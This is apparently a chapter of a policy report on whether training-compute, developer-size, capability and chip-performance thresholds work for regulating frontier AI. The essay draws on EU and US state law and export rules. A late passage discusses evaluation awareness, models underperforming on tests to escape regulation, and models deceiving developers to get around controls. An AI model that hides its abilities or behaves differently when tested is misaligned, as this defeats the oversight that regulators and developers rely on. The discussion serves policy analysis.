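In distillation, a developer trains a model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The teacher's developer has already done the work of finding out how to solve hard problems, and the student learns from the worked answers. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba with about 32 billion parameters. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, the original Qwen model scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the distilled version scored 62%. Some of that gain probably comes from the student learning from R1 to reason at length before answering.

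The extra training takes little compute. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one fifty-thousandth of the EU threshold. The student's total also includes its original training, but the counting rules already described exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Two models with the same total can therefore differ greatly in ability because one learned from a better teacher.

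Distillation also muddies the efficiency estimates. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources of a developer's advantage, and their formula counts only the student's own training. Some of what looks like better engineering may be compute that another company spent. If so, part of the progress below the frontier depends on someone else continuing to train large models, and it would slow if the strongest teachers became harder to query. (Developers do try to prevent bulk querying, which some customers conduct through resold accounts.)

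### More computation in use

Training compute is fixed once a developer releases a model, but a user can still decide how much computation to use on each problem. Using more is called inference scaling. The model can produce a longer chain of reasoning, or the user can run it many times and keep the best result.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 20 attempts, and the user can recognise a correct solution, as with a program that either works or fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 100. For a model the size of Kimi K2, 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each take 2 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a forty-millionth of its training compute. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that lacks a necessary idea may fail every time. But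 where repetition does help, it adds nothing to the total that the law measures.

*Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses repeated sampling or longer reasoning, though these figures are illustrative. Progress since OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 is evidence that the effect is large. Epoch AI finds that the best index score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Not all of the faster progress comes from inference, because developers also give reasoning models more reinforcement learning, which both the EU and California count as training.

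These first reasoning models already posed a problem for the thresholds then under discussion. In autumn 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball judged that probably neither would have met the definition in SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models that the governor had just vetoed (*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional).

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that when scale was the only route to the frontier, a regulator could watch a few companies with huge computing bills and roughly predict what their next models would do. If reasoning methods let more companies reach the frontier, the regulator will no longer know in advance which ones to watch. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only if it has noticed the model.

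### Tools and software around the model

A developer can also wrap a model in software, called a scaffold, that breaks a task into steps, runs the code the model writes, checks the results and tries again. AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, ran a test that bears on how much of a dangerous capability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

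In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and released it only to a limited group. The company reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, then described how AISLE tested much smaller models on some of the same flaws. The team isolated the faulty function from the operating system FreeBSD, added an explanation of what it did, and asked each of eight models to assess its security in a single request, without tools. All eight found the flaw. On a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, only one of the eight recovered the complete chain of reasoning.

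After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after its maintainers had fixed it. AISLE then ran the fixed version through each model three times and found that most of the models raised false alarms. The table shows the results for four of the models alongside Epoch's estimates of their training compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the fixed code | OpenBSD flaw |
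|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 5.5 × 10²³ | Found | 0 of 3 runs | Missed |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Found | 0 of 3 runs | Partly explained |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Found | 0 of 3 runs | Missed the key step |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Found | 3 of 3 runs | Fully explained |

All four models are below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, GPT-OSS-20b by a factor of 18. But the obvious objection to the test is that AISLE had already done the hardest part of the search. A real attacker or defender starts with hundreds of thousands of files and no hint about which function matters. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what these models would achieve alone, but replies that a good scaffold narrows the search in the same way before querying the model.

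False alarms make that narrowing harder. If a codebase had 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that spotted every flaw but also flagged half of the sound functions would produce 5,005 warnings, of which only 0.2% would be right. Someone would have to build a system to sort them, which is AISLE's business.

The small models also did not show that they could carry out an attack. Fort asked them how to get around a limit on the size of the attack code. None arrived at the method Mythos had used, and he did not test the alternatives they proposed. The Decoder describes a second report that reached similar conclusions about finding flaws and also left open whether Mythos was better at exploiting them. AISLE has since argued from public records of discovered flaws that its own system rivals Mythos at finding them. This is better evidence about complete systems than the original test,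 but AISLE has a stake in the result. Because AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, it is also weak evidence of what a small model could do in the same scaffold.

Models trained with well under 10²⁵ FLOP can do some of the work that made Mythos seem dangerous, and scaffold builders can supply some of the remaining capability. A threshold on a model's training compute does not cover those builders.

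### Narrow models trained on specialised data

A model that works only with protein or DNA sequences can lead its field with far less compute than a leading chatbot requires, because it doesn't have to learn unrelated subjects such as law or history. It might still help someone design a more dangerous virus. This is probably why Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for biological models at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than its general one. Training a sequence model with 10 billion parameters on two trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²³ operations, which is just above the biological threshold and more than 800 times below the general one.

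A lower threshold accounts for the difference in scale, but it does not make compute a better guide to what a biological model can do. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from a company that builds language models, points out that risk depends partly on the training data. Two sequence models trained with the same amount of compute could pose very different risks if only one was trained on sequences from viruses that infect people.

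The duty to report such models ended with the order. At that time, outside researchers had put only one known biological model above 10²³ operations. The EU's duties for large models apply only to general-purpose ones, and a model that handles only DNA would probably not count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, however much compute its developer used. California's SB 53 also applies only to general-purpose models, and only above 10²⁶ operations. A developer can therefore train a biological model with many times the compute of the old reporting threshold without coming under either law's duties for large models.

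### How long a lead lasts

These routes together determine how soon a capability spreads after the first company achieves it. One indicator is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind the leading model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. To allow for noise in the benchmarks, Epoch resampled the scores and counted the open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, or six under a stricter test that required the open model's score to be higher outright.

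The gap was 8 index points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a three-month lag and a 7-point gap for January 2023 to October 2025, so open models have not obviously been catching up. The true lag is probably longer than four months, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, and companies sometimes keep their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would make the lag closer to eight months. The difference may matter less in practical work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks as leading closed models.

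A second indicator is how long it takes for a model running on one consumer graphics card to match a frontier model's score. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated this at 6 to 12 months for a card that cost less than $2,500. Epoch first considered what fits in the card's memory. If developers compress each parameter to about half a byte, a model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 20 gibibytes. Working memory for a fairly short text adds 6.6 and other software about 2, so the total just fits within the card's 29.8. Epoch then compared the trend for the best models that fit on the card with the trend for the best models of any size. The smaller models lagged by 6.3 months on one composite index, about 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on a ranking based on users' preferences.

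Small models are more likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks, so Epoch thinks the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. Long chains of reasoning also need more memory than the calculation allows for. The estimate concerns running a model, which is far easier than training one, and somebody with a data centre still has to train it first. But once the parameters are public, users can run the model without going through a cloud company or chip exporter.

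### Hooker's and Ball's objections

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research laboratory, argued in a 2024 essay that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to *Beyond Training*, Hooker objects that they ignore what happens at inference and assume a stable relationship between training and capability. Cohere's primer, which draws on the essay, argues that compute does not determine capability, because cleaner data, fine-tuning, distillation and tools all improve a model with little additional training compute. It adds that capability does not determine risk, which also depends on where people deploy a model and what its developer has done to make it safe. The primer contrasts compute thresholds with the medical threshold for low birth weight, a measurement with a direct and well-evidenced connection to harm.

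The primer's examples are less persuasive than its argument. It notes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion, but parameter counts alone are a poor guide to training compute, as the Commission's examples showed. The regression by Mertens and colleagues is a fairer test. Across all 809 models, differences in compute explain only 32% of the variation in scores, which supports Hooker. For the best model in the latest period, however, compute accounts for 88% of performance, up from 77% for the best model in the earliest period. A threshold can therefore identify the leading models fairly well, even though it is a poor way to rank models in general.

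Ball's argument against compute thresholds, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), rests on companies' incentives. American law regulates banks more strictly as they grow, which works tolerably because banks want to grow. But compute is a cost, and companies try to reduce costs even when no law rewards them for it. This leaves a government with two bad choices. If it raises the threshold to follow the largest training runs, smaller companies will soon reach the same capabilities while staying below it. If it leaves the threshold alone, cheaper computing will bring much of the industry under the rule.

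In the later essay, Ball adds decentralised training, in which a developer spreads one run over several data centres. Splitting a run does not change its total, so a developer who uses 10²⁶ FLOP across four sites still has the duties that attach to 10²⁶, but the run is harder to detect. If each data centre has to identify only customers who use enough compute to train a regulated model, each of the four records 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reports nothing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* supports this concern, noting that software for recognising AI training from power use and network traffic becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several providers. Ball doubted that training spread over thousands of sites or millions of home computers would ever work, because the machines must constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters and distance slows the exchange.

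### Which replies hold up

Defenders of thresholds reply that the first system to reach a dangerous capability will usually be one of those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter article from autumn 2024, uses this argument to defend the same kind of first filter as Heim and Koessler do, and adds that the alternative, testing every new model, would be ruinous for start-ups. The 88% figure supports this reply, though the data behind it end in March 2025, when reasoning models were new. Since then reasoning has driven much of the progress, and Grok 4 suggests that an enormous training run need not produce the best model. But a filter only needs the most capable model to be among the large runs, even if it isn't the largest, and that is still usually true.

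If open-weight models follow in four to eight months, the threshold gives regulators notice of a capability and a short time to prepare for it. It does not confine the capability to companies that the law supervises.

The reply that governments can update thresholds is weaker. Raising a threshold can limit the number of models a regulator has to deal with. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the numbers growing faster each year. But a law meant to contain a capability after it has appeared needs a lower threshold, which is the conflict of purposes already described. Transformer acknowledges this conflict but sets it aside, so Ball's dilemma still applies to any such law.

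A government could replace the metric instead of adjusting the threshold's value, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that legislators provide for both. One candidate that Heim and Koessler consider highly promising is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. In principle this would correct for the drift that undermines a fixed threshold. But the regulator would need a reliable conversion rate, and estimates of the field's efficiency gains range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A single average would also treat two models from one company alike when their efficiency differed by a factor of 40.

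Transformer suggests also counting other kinds of compute. Lawmakers have partly done this by including reinforcement learning. Inference is much harder to include because the developer does not know at release how much computation each user will use on a problem.

Transformer responds to concerns about decentralised training by calling a secret frontier run "vanishingly unlikely", since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of being caught. This is still convincing for runs of that size, but a developer no longer needs one to reach last year's frontier capability. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, DeepSeek-V3.2's 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $3 million, excluding staff and experiments. A developer has no reason to hide a run of that size from a regulator, because it falls below the threshold for systemic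 risk and the duties attached to that threshold do not apply.

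## Thresholds based on developer size or tested capability

Lawmakers who doubt that training compute is a good proxy can instead base thresholds on the developer's spending, revenue or number of users. They can also test what a model can do and regulate it according to the result. Most frontier AI laws already combine a compute threshold with one or both of these measures.

### The argument for regulating companies

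Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan later proposed a replacement. Their 2025 paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argues that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers as companies, regardless of the properties of any one model.

One argument for thresholds based on developer size is that danger often depends on how a company combines its models. Hundreds of small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is far below a compute threshold. A developer might also have a highly capable autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Using the two together could create a serious risk that neither poses alone, and a rule applied to each model separately would not account for it.

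Other risks come from the developer's conduct rather than the model's properties. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch such failures. It might also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the other systems and people involved.

Because these practices can change at any time, Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, and American law regulates drugs product by product. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so the law largely regulates the bank itself rather than each product. They add that legislators can keep track of the five to ten American firms at the frontier more easily than they can follow changes in training methods.

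Their sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Research is covered if it aims to build general models with reasoning comparable to a typical human's. The $1 billion figure is only illustrative, and they suggest a legislature could count spending on compute alone or combine the spending test with a compute threshold.

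A developer could train several models above the American states' compute threshold before the billion-dollar spending test covered it. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, a billion dollars would pay for about 14 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Salaries and failed experiments would also count as spending, so the actual number of runs would be lower.

Regulating the company also avoids the need to define when a fine-tuned or recombined model counts as new, which a law requiring a report on every new model would have to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in the models it is training, storing or using.

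But a spending test has its own counting problems. A company that uses the same chips for research and for serving customers must decide how to divide the cost, and whether a project counts as covered research depends on its aim. Ball and Ramakrishnan address deliberate evasion, such as splitting research among subsidiaries. They argue that courts and regulators already have tools for this, including the common-control tests of banking law, and that evasion by so few firms would be easy to spot. Their argument does less to settle honest disagreements about what counts.

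Ball and Ramakrishnan's premises also support company-wide duties better than they support a company-size trigger. A law can use a model's training compute to decide whom it covers and then regulate the whole company. They accept that this would be a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the weaknesses of the compute trigger. The EU already does something similar. Providers of large models can show compliance with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. A provider that follows the code specifies who in the company is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risk, according to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

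### Revenue tests in the state laws

California's SB 53 takes this intermediate form and adds a size test. Under the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws, a frontier developer (one above the 10²⁶ line) is *large* if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, so a developer cannot avoid the test by moving its sales to a subsidiary.

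All frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal governance, the security of model weights and the company's own use of its models. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from that internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a law to cover these company-wide practices.

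New York's RAISE Act now has the same 10²⁶ and $500 million tests as California's law, but some of its duties are stricter (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). As first passed, it also covered distilled models and required a compute cost of at least $100 million, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation). Amendments that the governor signed on 27 March 2026 removed both provisions. The amendments also let a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes.

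Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table's Illinois details come from the version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315, senate version |
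|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also above $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must file an ownership and contact statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Large developers need an outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

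The revenue test also affects enforcement. In New York and in the Illinois senate text, the civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report an incident, but it does not face those penalties if it fails to. For a large developer, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, and $3 million for each later one.

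Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford an audit, but it is a poor guide to what its models can do. It also lags behind capability. Suppose a new company trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2027, starts selling it in January 2028 and takes in $2 billion that year. The company would not become a large frontier developer until January 2029, after a full year of sales.

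How a law combines financial and compute tests matters as much as the figures. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, eventually required a covered model to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, so the bill would not have covered it, and falling prices would have exempted ever larger runs. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly joins the same two figures with "or", so a model above 10²⁶ operations would stay covered even if prices fell.

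Size can also be measured by number of users. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act because it had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). The extra duties include removing illegal content and protecting minors, and breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of global revenue. A user threshold can cover a popular service that earns nothing, but it cannot count people who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

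### Three cases that strain a size rule

The table applies the main rules to three invented developers.

| Developer | $1 billion spending test | State laws | EU rules for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that spends $2 billion a year, has no revenue and trains a model above 10²⁶ | Covered | Basic duties only | Covered if it markets the model in the EU |
| Small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on how much it changes the model |
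| Foreign developer that only publishes weights, trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Covered only if it spends enough | Not covered | Covered only if the model's capabilities or impact are high enough |

A laboratory without revenue is the best case for Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test. Investors can fund years of research before a company sells anything, and a spending test would cover that research when a revenue test would not. Their test also counts planned spending, so a law could cover the laboratory from its first expensive year. Under the state laws, the laboratory would count as large only if a company with enough revenue controlled it, so having a wealthy minority investor would not be enough.

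Neither kind of size test covers the small firm. Under SB 53, a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. If the firm lightly fine-tunes a downloaded model trained with that much compute, the result appears to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original training. The firm still does not appear to be a frontier developer. New York's original provision on distilled models might have covered some of these firms.

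This case also weakens the example of the two models that are dangerous only together. Regulating the company helps if one company owns both models. But a small firm could download the capable agent from one developer and the model with biological knowledge from another, and a rule for large companies would not cover that firm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, "we do not have any very good answer." They think a second size-based rule might work while only a manageable number of firms build such models, but they expect that stage to be short. Strict limits on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would at least invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence. They also insist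 that frontier companies will still pose risks of their own and need their own rules. This is a good defence of regulating large companies, but it leaves small firms uncovered. The California legislature took a similar position, stating in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss foreign developers that only publish weights. Their sample text covers any "individual or entity" that spends enough, regardless of nationality, but an American regulator would have trouble checking the accounts of a company with no office or customers in the United States.

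The state laws do not exempt foreign developers. SB 53 counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, which seems to include publishing its weights. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. But a foreign developer's models may fall below the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of that amount. Even above the threshold, a developer that gives its models away may have too little revenue to count as large.

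The EU's duties for systemic-risk models have no general exemption for open licences. In autumn 2026 the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Such requests do not mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission is evidently willing to question foreign developers, but it is unclear whether it could make a developer with no business in Europe comply. Fining a publisher also would not remove copies of the weights that other people had already made.

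### Capability in EU law

A threshold based on tested capability applies regardless of who made the model or how much they spent. The EU AI Act already makes capability the legal standard. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" according to suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that the model has these capabilities.

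A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the presumption's threshold of 10²⁵, still meets the standard if it matches the most advanced models. Its provider then has the same two-week deadline for notifying the Commission under Article 52 of the EU AI Act. But the Act does not set a score that counts as a match, so a provider whose model is below the threshold has little reason to conclude that the model qualifies.

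The Commission can itself designate such models if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model that meets the standard. Better Regulation's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria that applied until 1 August 2026. The first three were the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute or its estimated cost. All three describe what went into the model, so the Commission would need other evidence, such as test results, to designate a small model with unusual abilities.

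DeepSeek-V3.2 shows how hard the timing would be. DeepSeek trained it with less than half of 10²⁵ FLOP, and on Epoch AI's index it scores four points below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The ranges for their scores overlap, so when DeepSeek released its model, the Commission could have argued that it roughly matched one of the most advanced models. But each new leading model raises the standard, and the comparison might no longer hold by the end of a slow investigation.

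A designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. This allows the Commission to correct a mistake or lift the designation from a model that has fallen behind. The Commission does not seem to have treated designation as urgent. It moved work on the designation criteria down its list of priorities for 2026, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Designation fills the gap below 10²⁵ only to the extent that the Commission looks for models there.

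### Levels set by developers or by a standards body

Developers also set capability thresholds for themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities, as defined in its own safety framework. A company can base such levels on specific dangers, which can't be distinguished by compute or revenue, but it can also choose levels that suit its own interests.

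The state laws use these private thresholds. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it defines and assesses the capability levels that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model reaches one. The developer must follow its framework. It can still raise a threshold before a model reaches it, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

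Under the state laws, compute and revenue determine which companies must have thresholds, and the companies' own tests determine which safeguards a model needs. This is close to what Toner and Fist recommended in 2023. At the time there was no agreed set of tests for dangerous capabilities, so they thought it was too early to write particular tests into law. They suggested that developers first report which tests they ran, and that regulators gradually turn the useful ones into requirements.

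Maldonado wants a public body to define the category instead. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, to define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. The centre would consult the industry and update the definition regularly. Maldonado argues that a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ will cover too many models, citing an Epoch AI forecast that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado also argues that it will miss efficient or distilled models with the same abilities.

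A federal definition could also keep state definitions consistent. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purpose. The department must also favour definitions that a company can apply before it begins training and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on test results would be hard to apply before training. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to adopt.

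Maldonado does not specify which tests the centre would use or what score would meet the threshold. The proposal also aims to cover both the models at the technological frontier and those that pose the greatest risks. These aims conflict in the same way as the two purposes of a compute threshold, so a standards body would have to choose between them before it could set a score.

### Where test results fail as a trigger

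A developer can forecast its compute before training, but it can test the finished model only afterwards. A law that applied only after a dangerous test result would not require the developer to guard the weights during the two to four months that a leading training run usually takes, even though a thief could already copy them. Developers can test unfinished versions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's capabilities are hardest to establish during training and may not be settled until training ends.

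Results also depend on how hard the testers try. The later techniques that Heim and Koessler described can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so a tester who leaves them out may greatly underestimate what a determined user could achieve. The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a rule covers any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in one attempt. If attempts are independent and any success counts, the model solves about 49% of the tasks in three attempts and 59% in four, so the rule would cover it only if the testers allowed a fourth attempt.

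Tests can also overstate a capability. In AISLE's FreeBSD test, GPT-OSS-20b would have received a perfect score if only the flaws it found had counted, but it wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired code in all three runs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous capability brings new legal duties, developers have an incentive to avoid looking for one or to keep the results quiet. This matters because the public still relies on developers for most of what it knows about their models.

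Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a 0.83 probability of rating a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. A model that recognises a test could behave differently during it, and a good result would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in use. The experiment does not show that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

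Under the state laws, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. This exception lets testers look for deception without filing a report each time they find it, but the state may not learn of a warning sign that appears only in such tests.

These weaknesses do the most damage when a low score frees a developer from regulation. The EU lets a provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP use benchmark results to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, so the provider could gain from weak testing or a model that underperforms. In California, compute and revenue determine which companies the law covers, so a low score does not exempt a developer. A large developer could still use a weak test to avoid the safeguards in its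 own framework, but it would have to publish a summary of the results and meet the law's other duties.

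## Performance thresholds for chips

A chip threshold applies before there is a model to measure or test. Under American export rules, a seller needs a licence to send chips above a set performance level to China and certain other countries. The seller can work out a chip's performance figure from its data sheet, and the figure doesn't depend on what the buyer later does with the chip.

### How the rules measure a chip

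Most of the work in training or running a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate, and data sheets count it as two operations. Total processing performance (TPP) is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each number it multiplies:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

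NVIDIA's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast but the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same. If TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Data sheets also list a higher speed for networks with many zeros, which the chip can skip, but the rules use the lower, "dense" figure. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's guide to a rule that has since been rescinded, equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 each, which agrees with the H100 calculation.

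Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4. Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts toward the area, so a designer can't lower the figure by adding cheap, older circuitry.

### Rule and redesign

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began to take effect on 7 October 2022. It combined a performance test with a test of interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because slow links delay chips that share a training run. The performance threshold was 4,800, in the units later called total processing performance (TPP). According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors*, the rule covered only chips with a transfer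 rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second.

But the rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a designer could avoid it by making a chip that failed one. NVIDIA's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of 600. NVIDIA sold the A800 for the Chinese market, with the same TPP but a link speed of 400. It then reduced the link speed of the much faster H100 to make the H800 for China, which kept the full TPP of 15,830.

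A year later the agency dropped the interconnect test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips the first rule didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. The new rule kept the threshold of 4,800, which alone was enough to cover the A800 and H800, and added a test for performance density.

| TPP | Performance density | Exports to China under the 2023 rule |
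|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to the agency, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to the agency, which has 25 days to object |

The density threshold is meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a designer split an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a licence. If the designer split it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583, just under the floor of 1,600, and would not need a licence. The buyer would then have to connect ten chips to replace one, over links far slower than the wires inside a single chip.

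Density rises as factories pack more transistors into the same area, so a fixed limit could gradually come to cover ordinary gaming hardware, much as the old supercomputer rule came to cover ordinary computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore exempted chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not "designed or marketed" for data centres. Whether a chip needs a licence can thus depend on how its maker markets it. For example, a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 8 needs one if it is sold for data centres but not if it is sold for games. Companies could still export gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China after notifying the agency.

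NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9. This put it about 1% below the 2,400 line and 9% below the density of 3.2 that would have required notice. The rule no longer limited interconnect speed, so NVIDIA gave the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's, because neither TPP nor density measures memory.

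| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | Free until the 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025 |
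| H200 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Licence, case by case since January 2026 |

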